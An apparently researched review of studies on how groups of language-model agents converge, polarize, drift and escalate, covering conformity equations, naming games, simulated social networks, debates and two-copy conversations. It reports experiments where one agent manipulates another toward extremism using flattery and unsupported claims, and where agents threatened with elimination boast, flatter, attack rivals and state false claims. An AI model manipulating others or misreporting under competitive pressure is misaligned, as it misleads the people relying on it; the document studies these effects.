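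News reports compared the 1,000 agents with the 150 to 300 people that some researchers consider the limit for a stable human social network. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, rightly urges caution about this comparison, since people have relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents had only a list of choices. The prompt gave them almost no basis for choosing except the majority's choice.

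### Does the majority or the leaning win?

A follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), replaced the meaningless labels with real opinions. It tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions, most of them political or social, such as mandatory versus voluntary voting. The method was otherwise much the same, but the equation now included a leaning toward one of the two positions.

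Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved from an even split to supporting "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 of the 50 agents started out supporting biological sex classification, some groups still moved to self-identification. When 45 did, virtually every group stayed with biological sex classification. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting majority.

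The equation predicts the result from the strength of conformity and the leaning. For more than 60% of the pairs, Gemma fell in the range where a large enough starting majority could hold the group against its own leaning. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 Mini, both run with little or no reasoning. Simulations of 20 pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured, broadly confirmed the predictions.

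The study calls such a group misaligned because it settled on the opposite position from the one it would have reached from an even start. The term doesn't indicate which position is better. The result is still troubling for a committee considering a value question, because the same agents can reach opposite and equally firm conclusions depending on how many started on each side.

Other experiments suggest that a model's own leaning usually matters more than the majority's view. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of three small models on a grid, where each agent saw only its four neighbours' choices of yes or no. At the lowest temperature, neighbours had the strongest pull on Llama 3.1 8B, estimated at 0.35 per neighbour, but the model's own leaning was estimated at 2.8. By those estimates, an agent whose four neighbours had all chosen the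 answer it disfavoured would still pick its preferred answer about 94% of the time. The agents agreed because they had the same preference and hardly needed to interact.

A preference for the word "yes" over "no" probably explains part of this bias. De Marzo and colleagues found the preference so strong that even swapping the labels at random did not remove it, so they used letters instead. But bias can also dominate on real topics. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), adding the model's built-in bias to standard equations for opinion change accounted for most of the improvement in predictions, although neighbours' opinions still helped.

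### Biases that appear only in groups

In Okawa's equation, a large group that starts evenly divided always moves toward its agents' leaning, and if the agents have no leaning, the group has no preferred direction. Experiments with a different kind of interaction have found exceptions to both patterns. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the naming game, which researchers developed to study how a population comes to share a word.

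1. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
2. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees what its partner chose and remembers its last five encounters, including the choices and scores.
4. The software picks another pair, and continues until almost all encounters produce a match.

The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have a reason to match their partners but aren't told to bring the whole group into agreement. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's word probabilities for each of the 1,365 memories an agent can have, including the empty one. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly.

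They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, choosing pairs likely to reveal social biases. In groups of 24, the interaction had three kinds of effect:

- **Amplifying a bias.** Llama 3.1 70B agents that already tended to choose "Mexican" over "American" became more likely to settle on it as a group.
- **Creating a bias.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often.
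- **Reversing a bias.** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

Models with similar individual preferences could also move in opposite directions as groups. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

A slight bias grows because of how agents respond to experience. The forerunner of this study, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), traced the first few moves of Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between the letters Q and M. With no memory, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

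The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experiences. An agent that plays M while its partner plays Q, then switches to Q while its partner plays M, next chooses M 85% of the time. If agents treated the letters alike, one with the same history but the letters swapped would choose Q equally often, but it does so only 45% of the time. Testing a model once with an empty memory cannot reveal this bias, because it appears only when the model responds to a history. As more agents choose M, their partners have more successes with M to remember, and the group settles on it.

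Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognize the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reply that researchers can still study dynamics that vary between models. Recognition could well explain why the agents agree on a word, but it less naturally explains why they favour M over Q or why different models settle on different words.

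Larger groups make these biases more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Early accidents that could decide the outcome in a small group average out in a large one. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

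This result can be reconciled with the 1,000-agent study, in which larger groups found it harder to agree, because the agents interacted differently. In that study, agents read a list of everyone's choices, so adding agents made the list longer. In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time, and adding agents mainly reduces the effect of chance. A debate in which all agents read each other's answers is closer to the 1,000-agent study, though agents in a debate can usually also see their own earlier answers.

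### What the models leave out

The most important omission from these equations is the content of arguments. A peer that chooses A counts as +1 whether it offers a proof, a guess or no reason at all. Tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues showed that real agents do respond to content.

Okawa's equation could represent an argument as a change in the leaning, h, which the model otherwise holds constant. The strongly conforming group had settled at -0.83, with most agents choosing B. If every agent then heard an argument that would raise a lone agent's chance of choosing A from 52.5% to 55%, the group would move only to -0.80. If the argument would raise that chance to a little over 60%, however, the majority for B could no longer sustain itself, and the group would eventually switch to A. Good arguments might therefore seem to have no effect on a conforming group until one of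 them, or several together, became strong enough to change nearly everyone's choice.

This calculation assumes that all the agents hear the argument and respond to it equally. It also can't distinguish learning from copying. The engineers pooling their evidence about the bridge would converge too, so a curve that closely fits the opinion shift does not show that the agents ignored one another's reasons.

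Flint and colleagues tried a version of the naming game in which agents gave brief reasons for their word choices. Biases still appeared and grew stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version. A reason for preferring one arbitrary word is unlikely to contain much evidence, so we can learn little from this experiment about debates over difficult policy or moral questions.

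Okawa's main model also reduces each answer to one of two options, so the average m measures how many agents take a side, not how extreme their positions are. A group that moves from 0.05 to 0.88 has gained many more supporters of A, but their views may be no stronger than before.

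## Do simulated societies of models split into camps or drift in one direction?

Simulated societies can do either. A population can split into two lasting camps when agents can choose whom they talk to. Otherwise, it tends to gather on one side, which depends on the model, the personas and the wording of the question.

### A thousand agents that choose their partners

The best evidence that simulated societies split into camps comes from Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*. They ran populations of 1,000 agents, mostly on GPT-3.5. In rounds of three stages each, the agents discussed one of three American political issues: which party to support, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Each agent started with a few contacts and a position on a five-point scale from left to right, but no name, background or memories. The starting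 positions roughly followed a bell curve, with 40% of agents neutral.

1. Each agent writes down reasons for its current opinion.
2. Each agent decides whether to keep talking to its current partner. If it declines, the software assigns it a new one at random. The agent then writes a message meant to persuade its partner, and the software links the two so that they can meet again.
3. Each agent reads the messages from its contacts and chooses a position on the scale again.

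The initial bell curve of opinions disappeared in fewer than ten rounds. By the end, neutral agents made up 22.5% of the population on party support, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. The rest had split into left- and right-leaning camps, and the left-leaning camp was larger on all three issues.

Piao and colleagues measure polarization as the average distance of opinions from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. A population split evenly between the two extremes scores 2, but so does one in which everyone is at the same extreme. The score therefore can't distinguish two camps from agreement on an extreme position, and the evidence for camps is in the distribution of opinions.

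### Why the left-leaning camp was larger

Earlier studies had found that OpenAI's models lean left. To see how this bias affected the population of agents, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion and had one try to persuade the other of it. Although neither agent had heard any reason to change sides, right-leaning agents sometimes moved left, while left-leaning agents never moved right.

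Even a small difference in how often each side's agents switch camps adds up over many rounds. If each right-leaning agent had a 2% chance per round of switching and no left-leaning agent ever did, about half of the right-leaning camp would have switched after 35 rounds.

The agents often failed to stay in character. One that was supposed to be neutral wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. These lapses occurred at all three stages, most often when agents updated their opinions. They were 6.8 percentage points more common among right-leaning agents than left-leaning ones.

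Piao and colleagues then added a self-check. Each agent compared its message with its current opinion and rewrote the message until the two matched. It also checked that any new opinion was plausible given the messages it had received. The self-check reduced inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue. The population still split, but the camps were now balanced. Piao and colleagues conclude that interaction caused the split and that the model's bias caused only the imbalance.

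That is a reasonable reading, since two camps appeared with and without the check. But besides removing a bias, the check tells agents to stick to the position they hold, which helps camps persist. The measure of inconsistency also counts any change in an agent's position after it talks to someone who agrees with it as an error, though two people with different reasons for the same view may sensibly become surer of it after talking.

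### What keeps the camps apart

As the rounds went on, the share of agents' contacts that were within their own camp rose by 157–383% and ended between 48.5% and 88.3%. Nobody had told the agents to prefer like-minded partners, but they described agents in their own camp more favourably than those in the other.

The most informative experiment replaced this self-chosen network with a random or fixed one, and one camp then came to dominate the population. To see why, suppose 60% of agents lean left and 40% lean right. With random partners, a right-leaning agent hears from the left about 60% of the time, and more often as the larger camp grows. If it can keep 85% of its contacts within its own camp, it hears from the left only 15% of the time, and the smaller camp can survive.

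Agents also tended to become more extreme after hearing from more radical members of their own camp. Those that became more extreme had accumulated more supporting arguments, much as persuasive-arguments theory predicts for people. Agents that heard from the other side did not reliably become more moderate and sometimes became more extreme, but several of those comparisons rest on fewer than 50 interactions. Because agents chose their contacts, those already becoming more extreme may have sought out radical partners.

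Agents outside the laboratory form similar networks. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Macy, 2026) examined 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social-media platform populated by language models. Similar agents tended to connect, and agents influenced one another. The experiment with replaced networks is useful because it is hard to tell from records like these how much of the similarity comes from agents choosing similar contacts and how much from agents growing more like the contacts they have.

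Piao and colleagues found comparable results with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and with different starting networks and opinions. They also report that their core findings held when agents discussed whether the Earth is flat, where evenly matched arguments can't explain a split. Assigning agents starting positions and letting them choose partners seems to be enough to split them, so a split over gun control isn't evidence that the two sides have equally good arguments.

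### Trying to bring the camps back together

Piao and colleagues tested five interventions on a population that had been discussing party support for 35 rounds and had already split. Each intervention lasted five more rounds.

| Intervention | Fall in polarization score |
|---|---|
| Telling agents to be open to persuasion | 11.8% |
| Adding influencers that send everyone neutral messages | 8.8% |
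| Making agents interact at random | about 3% |
| Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents | about 2% |
| Telling agents to seek out partners with diverse views | about 0.5% |

For random interaction and for seeking diverse partners, the percentages come from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

Changing the agents' instructions worked better than changing their contacts, except when the instruction was to seek out diverse partners. Those agents hardly changed, because the network was nearly fixed by then and they met few new partners. The success of telling agents to be open-minded is not very surprising, since telling an agent to be open to persuasion is close to telling it to change its opinion.

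The small effect of random interaction could hide the beginning of a takeover by one camp, as happened with a random network in the earlier experiment. The average distance from neutral might hardly have fallen even as the smaller camp shrank. The statistical tests also treat six consecutive rounds as separate observations, but opinions largely carry over from one round to the next, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

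*Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes another simulated platform that was similarly hard to repair. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg at the University of Amsterdam ran its agents on GPT-4o and tried six changes, including chronological news feeds, more prominence for diverse viewpoints, and hidden follower counts. None worked satisfactorily, and some made matters worse. Chronological feeds spread attention more evenly but brought extreme content to the top.

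Neutral influencers may reduce polarization more before a population has split into firm camps. In a separate experiment with 100 agents, they lowered the polarization score by 28.5%, about three times as much as in the population that had already split. The two populations also differed in size, so timing may not be the only reason.

### Fixed networks and drift to the right

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents for eight rounds, using four small models. Each community had a fixed network, so agents could not choose their partners. In most networks, the software marked some connections as friendly and others as unfriendly. An agent received its messages in two groups, from sources it "tends to agree with" and from sources it "tends to disagree with".

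On political questions, agents played personas based on profiles of real people, and agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". On mathematics questions, they chose between two answers, and each agent had seen the solution to a different problem. They had to answer immediately, without any working. Each agent answered five times per round, and its opinion was the average of those answers on a scale from -1 to 1, so three votes for one option and two for the other gave 0.2. The agent then wrote a two-sentence message with a reason for its position.

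Agents remembered nothing from earlier rounds, including their own answers. Asking them again without any messages would therefore have given the same mix of answers, apart from chance. This means the opening vote can serve as a control for agents changing their answers by reconsidering alone, and the later changes must come from what the messages added to the prompt.

El and colleagues describe each community by its average opinion and its conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. If 16 agents are at 0.2 and 16 at -0.2, the average is 0 and the conviction is 0.04, a state they call indifference. If 16 are at 1 and 16 at -1, the average is still 0 but the conviction is 1, which they call polarization. High conviction with nearly everyone on one side is consensus. Conviction here means an agent gives the same answer every time, which it can do whether its view is mild or extreme.

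Over the eight rounds, indifference became less common and consensus steadily more common. The shares of the three states are harder to interpret, because El and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each model so that each state would contain about a third of the observations. If 29 fully committed agents agree with a political statement and three disagree, the community has reached consensus by the boundary for GPT-4o-mini but is polarized by the boundary for Llama-3.1-8B.

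Discussion helped on mathematics, where it corrected wrong majorities more often than it overturned right ones with all four models. Accuracy often barely changed in the debates described earlier, but those agents usually reasoned before they voted. Here, no agent had seen any reasoning before the first messages. The experiment didn't include agents that reasoned for longer alone, so the gain may come from reasoning at all rather than from hearing other agents' reasons.

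El and colleagues also fitted an equation, related to the conformity equation in the previous section, to estimate how strongly agents influence one another. For every model, friendly neighbours with the right answer had more influence than friendly neighbours with the wrong one. Those with the right answer may have given better reasons. But the equation uses only a rough estimate of how each agent leans on each question. If agents already leaned toward the right answer more than the estimate showed, neighbours with that answer would appear more persuasive than they were.

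Three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements. Agreeing is the right-leaning answer to six of the statements in the table and the left-leaning answer to the other six.

| Model | Communities leaning right, start → end | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% → 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% → 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 37% | 8% | 3% |
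| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% → slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Group polarization could explain Gemma's result, since most of its communities leaned right at the start. It can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, because most of that model's communities started on the left and the net movement was still to the right.

These results come from only twelve statements, however. Each model discussed each statement in 40 communities, so a single statement could account for up to 8.3 percentage points of a model's shift, which is more than GPT-4o-mini's whole shift. Gemma's larger shift must involve at least three statements. The political labels are also debatable. El and colleagues count agreement with "Farm subsidies distort markets and should be phased out" as right-leaning, but many economists on the left would also agree. El and colleagues also chose statements on which the agents' answers varied,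 so the drift may be weaker on issues where a model has a firm view.

### Why these communities did not stay split

For two camps to last in a fixed network, agents need to resist or reject what the other side tells them. In El and colleagues' estimates, agents rarely did this, even with "unfriendly" neighbours, with whom they were told they usually disagree. On political statements, the pull of a friendly neighbour ranged from 0.99 for Gemma to 3.00 for GPT-4o-mini. An unfriendly neighbour pushed GPT-4o-mini agents away with a strength of only 0.47, had almost no effect on Qwen agents, and drew Gemma and Llama agents slightly toward its view.

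This fits with the experiment in which Piao and colleagues replaced the network. Their agents could stay in separate camps without being repelled by opponents, because they could stop talking to them. Once they lost that option, one camp took over. In both studies, camps were hard to maintain among agents who had to keep listening to each other, even though the studies seem to conflict on whether models polarize. The one exception El and colleagues note is that personas with strong opposing preferences could keep a community divided despite the social pressure.

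Which agents talk to each other can also decide which side wins. El and colleagues had agents discuss the same question four times in each of two networks. The community stayed on its original side in all four runs on a random network, but crossed to the other side in all four on a square grid. They describe this as uncommon. More often, repeated runs with the same personas, question and network ended differently, so a single run is weak evidence about what a group of agents will do.

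### Like-minded groups that soften or harden

When all the members of a group start with the same opinion and the group still moves toward the centre, the likely cause is the model's own leaning, because each member's peers were arguing for the original view.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) found that Republican agents talking only to other Republicans became more moderate, moving closer to the answers of a "default" agent with no political persona. Democratic agents behaved similarly. The researchers then trained the underlying model toward a Republican viewpoint, using only text the model itself had written, and repeated the debates with the same personas. The agents now tended to align with the new default. Since the personas had not changed, this is some of the clearest evidence that the model's leaning causes the drift.

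In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello also found like-minded agents drifting from their starting view. According to a summary by their research group, NERDS, they measured how many agents changed opinion during a conversation and how often the second agent followed once the first had drifted. A high rate of following doesn't prove that the first agent influenced the second, since two copies of one model might have drifted the same way separately.

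Other simulated groups polarize. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) found that extreme positions were common when agents heard mainly from those who agreed with them, but not when they heard from everyone. The group's size, its starting opinions and the agents' personas all affected the result. Like-minded company therefore doesn't have a single effect on language models, because it removes opposing arguments but leaves the model's own leaning in place, and either can matter more.

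A group can also drift because a few members never change their minds. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents shifted toward persistently biased ones, and shifted further when the bias was stronger. For example, if a neutral agent starts at 0 and each round moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward an unchanging source at 2, it reaches 1.3 after ten rounds. The source can have this effect without good arguments or a majority. In the Republican and Democratic debates, the default agent held its position throughout, so it may have had the same effect whenever it took part.

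### What determines the direction

El and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of model matters, since their four models discussed the same statements with the same kinds of personas but drifted by different amounts. In the two large studies, GPT-3.5 drifted left and newer models drifted right, but the choice of model may not explain the difference. Piao and colleagues also used other issues, a five-point scale and agents with no background, and any of these could have changed the direction. El and colleagues also ran mixed communities of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their equation again predicted agents' next opinions better than simpler methods did. This suggests that stronger models influence one another in similar ways, but it doesn't show which way they drift.

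Personas with little detail probably make drift more likely. Piao and colleagues gave each agent only an opinion, so a single line of the prompt had to outweigh the model's usual way of discussing politics. El and colleagues gave each agent a paragraph on its age, religion, politics and temperament, and repeated it in every round. Their agents still drifted, so a detailed persona doesn't always prevent drift.

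In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents occasionally failed to adopt their assigned opinions, even before they exchanged a message. An experimenter who records the assigned opinion as the starting point would mistake this initial difference for an effect of the discussion. Once the agents began talking, their opinions moved closer together with every model except Grok, usually toward a point that depended on the topic. Agents further from that point moved more, and most of the movement came in the first round.

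The wording of a question can also produce drift unrelated to its subject, as with the preference for "yes" over "no" described earlier. The paper on pairs of agents therefore tested each topic in a normal and a negated form. El and colleagues found such drift on mathematics questions, even though each of the two options was correct equally often. Among Llama communities, the share favouring one option fell from 39% to 16% during the discussion. Their political comparison balanced the statements to cancel this effect, but Piao and colleagues' scale for party support has no such safeguard.

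Finally, the result can come from the instructions. Piao and colleagues asked agents to persuade their partners, which encourages one-sided messages. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the prompt for "firm" agents says that they will more readily believe information that supports their beliefs than information that contradicts them, which is close to a definition of confirmation bias. If these agents keep their opinions for longer, they have followed the prompt, and we learn little about how models behave without it. The paper also includes a solo condition, in which an agent sees its own earlier reasoning but no other agent's. This at least makes it possible to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the other agents.

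### Do people change their minds this way?

Researchers build many of these simulations to study people. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, the 2025 preprint of the thousand-agent study, claimed a "systematic similarity" between people and agents. It suggested that its strategies could be "readily transferred to human communication", for example by using neutral, authoritative bots. The version published in October 2026 dropped "human-like" from the title. It describes the agents' behaviour as consistent with patterns in people, and treats the strategies as a source of hypotheses that still need testing. The results hardly changed between the two versions, and the later wording fits them better.

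The self-check gave two camps of similar size, as in American politics, but this is limited evidence of realism because many processes can produce such a split. A simulation could match the final distribution while its agents changed their minds far more often than people do, or for different reasons. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a critical review from 2025, describes more demanding comparisons. For example, one study of simulated Twitter discussions compared the average error in attitudes, their diversity, and the shape of their changes over time. Even these comparisons are between groups, which can match despite large errors about individuals.

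The speed and size of the changes give reason for doubt. Almost every neutral agent in the gun control simulation took a side, whereas the average discussion group in the deliberative polls described earlier hardly moved. The formats differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but nothing in the polls resembles this near-total loss of neutral positions.

El and colleagues make a similar point about their own results and treat any resemblance to human opinion change as a hypothesis. That resemblance matters much less for a committee of language models, because its members are the same kind of agent as those in the simulations and may drift or split whether or not people would.

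## Can two models talk each other into stronger claims?

A long conversation between two agents shows what escalates more clearly than the simulated societies, where each agent exchanged messages with many others. Suppose two agents both think a city should probably close one shopping street to cars. After talking, they may make a stronger claim, that the whole city should ban cars. They may make the same claim with higher confidence, going from 70% to 95% sure. They may keep the same proposal and confidence but use more intense language, such as calling traffic a plague. Or they may repeat "close the street" forty times. Only the first changes what the agents recommend, although a reader could easily take any of the others for stronger support.

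### One agent with orders to radicalize another

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had one agent, the influencer, try to make another, the target, more extreme over 30 turns. The target played one of 3,309 personas, each based on one American adult who answered the 2024 General Social Survey. Both agents ran on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

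1. The agents chat until the influencer identifies a belief that matters to the target, such as that time outdoors is good for mental and physical health. The target then names a related belief of its own. From a list of ten trivial opinions, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, it also picks the one it cares about least.
2. The software removes this chat from the history and starts new conversations. In some, the influencer reinforces the important belief. In others, it promotes the unimportant one. Each kind has a control in which the influencer discusses the same belief neutrally.
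3. Every five turns, the target answers six questions about the belief. They cover its importance, the difference in warmth toward its supporters and opponents, the money and time the target would give to it, and whether the target would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for it. The software leaves these answers out of the history too, so they can't affect later ones.

Both kinds of influence raised all six measures above their controls. After subtracting each control, Seckin and colleagues found that reinforcing an important belief had a larger effect than promotion on every measure. These differences grew during the conversation.

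The paper shows these effects in graphs but doesn't give their sizes as numbers. It says that promoting an unimportant belief had a small effect on support for violent protest. That support fell at first with both the influencer and the control, and a gap between them appeared only after about ten turns.

The influencers tried several approaches, including flattery, agreement, emotional appeals and claims without evidence. All of them had more effect than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure. Most of the target's answers rose quickly and then levelled off or fell back, so they did not keep getting more extreme.

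Reinforcing one belief also affected the related belief, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable, so the target wasn't simply giving higher numbers to every question. The result is weaker evidence that one belief influences another, because some pairs were nearly the same belief. In one pair, one belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the other was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

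The six measures covered how committed the target was to a fixed belief, not whether it made a stronger claim. An agent that becomes more willing to go to war over the benefits of time outdoors has not adopted a more extreme view of those benefits, and is probably playing a more fervent character.

Some of the increase may also come from targets copying numbers. Under its instructions, the influencer would give its cause 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month, while the neutral agent would give zero hours and zero dollars. If the agents mentioned these figures, targets could have moved toward them, which would have widened the gap from both sides.

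The answers were also self-reports by an agent playing a role, with no real money or time at stake. Rewording the question about war changed the results. By the end of the conversations, 6–8% of answers about the reinforced belief included a reminder that the target was an AI, although removing those answers did not change the overall pattern. Seckin and colleagues found similar effects with Qwen3-8B, so the result isn't specific to Llama, but both models are small.

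The influencer was instructed to push the other agent and keep its own position fixed, so only the other agent's position could change. The experiment is good evidence that someone could use one agent to manipulate another, and that a detailed persona gives an attacker material to exploit, but it is poor evidence that two agents without such instructions would radicalize each other.

### Both sides expect to win

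In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran debates among ten models. In each debate, two models took opposite sides of a policy motion and made three speeches each. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, and was free to change its earlier estimate. The table gives the average estimates, with 60 debates in each row.

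| Debaters | After first speech | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The models were already overconfident in the opening round, when they had not seen their opponent's speech. They then became more confident as they read the arguments against them. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

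Only one side can win, so the two models' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. By the end, they added up to about 167% on average. Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of estimates logically impossible, which is a little too strong for any single debate. Neither model had seen the other's latest speech when it gave its estimate, so two models that had each just spoken well could both reasonably put their chances above 50%. But exactly half of all debaters win, so well-calibrated estimates must average 50% across all the debates, even if one side of the motion is easier to defend. The opposing side won about 70% of these debates, according to judges that were themselves language models and often disagreed.

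Telling copies of the same model that each had an even chance of winning removed most of the problem. None of those debates ended with both sides putting their chances above 75%, and most of the remaining rise came between the first and second estimates. Part of that rise may have been a correction, since two of the ten models started well below 50%, but a correction should have stopped at 50%.

These numbers measure a model's confidence that it will win, not its confidence in the motion. The software assigned the sides, so a model could expect to win with a case it would reject if asked directly. Its estimate could also rise without its claims becoming stronger. The estimates are only a rough measure of what a model's own reasoning supports. When the private notes included a number, the stated estimate didn't match it in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the kind of debate.

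It is also unclear how much the opponent contributed, because the study had no control in which a model made three speeches without reading any replies. Brauer and colleagues found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they repeatedly stated their own view, and something similar could have happened here.

When the prompt asked models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might, their average confidence rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Confidence rose by 6.7 points among copies told that they faced a highly skilled debater, and by 11.1 points among copies that weren't told this. The models were still overconfident, since an average of 70% is 20 points too high. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

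### Debating to avoid elimination

Competition also affects how agents write. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that only one could win and that the loser would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. The instructions still described the task as the agents' first priority. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, four leading models of the time.

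The models worked on difficult search questions with known answers, open-ended research questions, and short persuasive essays on social issues. In another version, a non-competing judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round. The table compares these debates with ordinary ones among the same four models.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of elimination | Threat and fair judge |
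|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions, competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions, competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays, competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The score for competitive behaviour combines a language model's ratings of boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language. The factuality score comes from checking an answer's claims against search results, so a lower score means more claims were false or unsupported.

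Besides making the language more intense, the threat led agents to exaggerate the value of their own proposals and make less reliable statements about the subject. Neither measure shows whether the essays took more extreme positions on the social issues, because the task fixed which side to argue.

Competitive behaviour increased much more on the two open-ended tasks than on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents have more room to compete when there is no correct answer to converge on. That would be a problem for committees on value questions, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, a persuasive essay is likely to contain strong language even without a threat.

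The share of debates that drifted off topic also rose from 14.7% to 80.7% for the persuasive essays and from 14.7% to 30.0% for the search questions, but it fell from 25.4% to 17.5% for the research questions.

A fair judge reduced competitive behaviour on all three tasks, but accuracy on the search questions dropped to 0.10. Ma and colleagues think the feedback may have discouraged the speculative guesses that these difficult searches require. A biased judge, which praised favoured agents whatever they wrote, increased flattery. Making agents vote for the worst proposal also reduced competitive behaviour, but their votes became more aggressive and self-protective as rounds passed and agents were eliminated.

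The ordinary debates are the most relevant comparison for a committee, because few people would threaten its members with removal. The same models showed little competitive behaviour in those debates, so reading one another's answers was not enough to make them competitive. This fits with Chen and colleagues, who reported that their competitive format was much worse at finding mistakes than their cooperative ones.

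### Conversations with no task

Two copies of a model can also escalate when they have nothing to win or decide. Anthropic described such conversations in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies and gave them a minimal instruction, for example that they had complete freedom.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most had moved to themes such as cosmic unity. Many exchanged Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

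Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a specific task or role. One test conversation began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in Buddhist phrases.

In the conversation that Anthropic prints as a representative example, the copies start by wondering how each of them handles uncertainty. Later, one says that they have gone "from questioning our nature to embodying consciousness", a much stronger claim for which neither copy has offered any evidence. The language then becomes more ecstatic until the copies make hardly any claims and exchange folded-hands emoji and descriptions of silence.

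*The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the drift begins with a leaning toward spiritual subjects that is too small to notice in an ordinary reply. Each copy responds to the other's last message and adds a little more of the same. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. This resembles the feedback in Okawa's equation when conformity is strong, except that a conversation has no fixed set of options to limit the growth. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be used to predict which of a model's many slight leanings will grow.

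The length of the conversation also matters. When the copies could end it at any point, they usually did after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual stage. Much of the strangest material therefore comes from making agents continue past the point where they would usually have stopped.

Models can fall into repetition even without being trained as assistants. Researchers gave a short opening sentence to two base models, which are trained only to continue text, and had them take turns. The models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, came from different companies and had no instructions. Most of the conversations started coherently and later became repetitive, and in many, both models kept producing the same short phrase. Each repetition makes the next more likely, because a phrase that has already appeared several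 times is a likely continuation of the text. This kind of loop can make a statement look emphatic although the models have added no support for it.

### What newer models do

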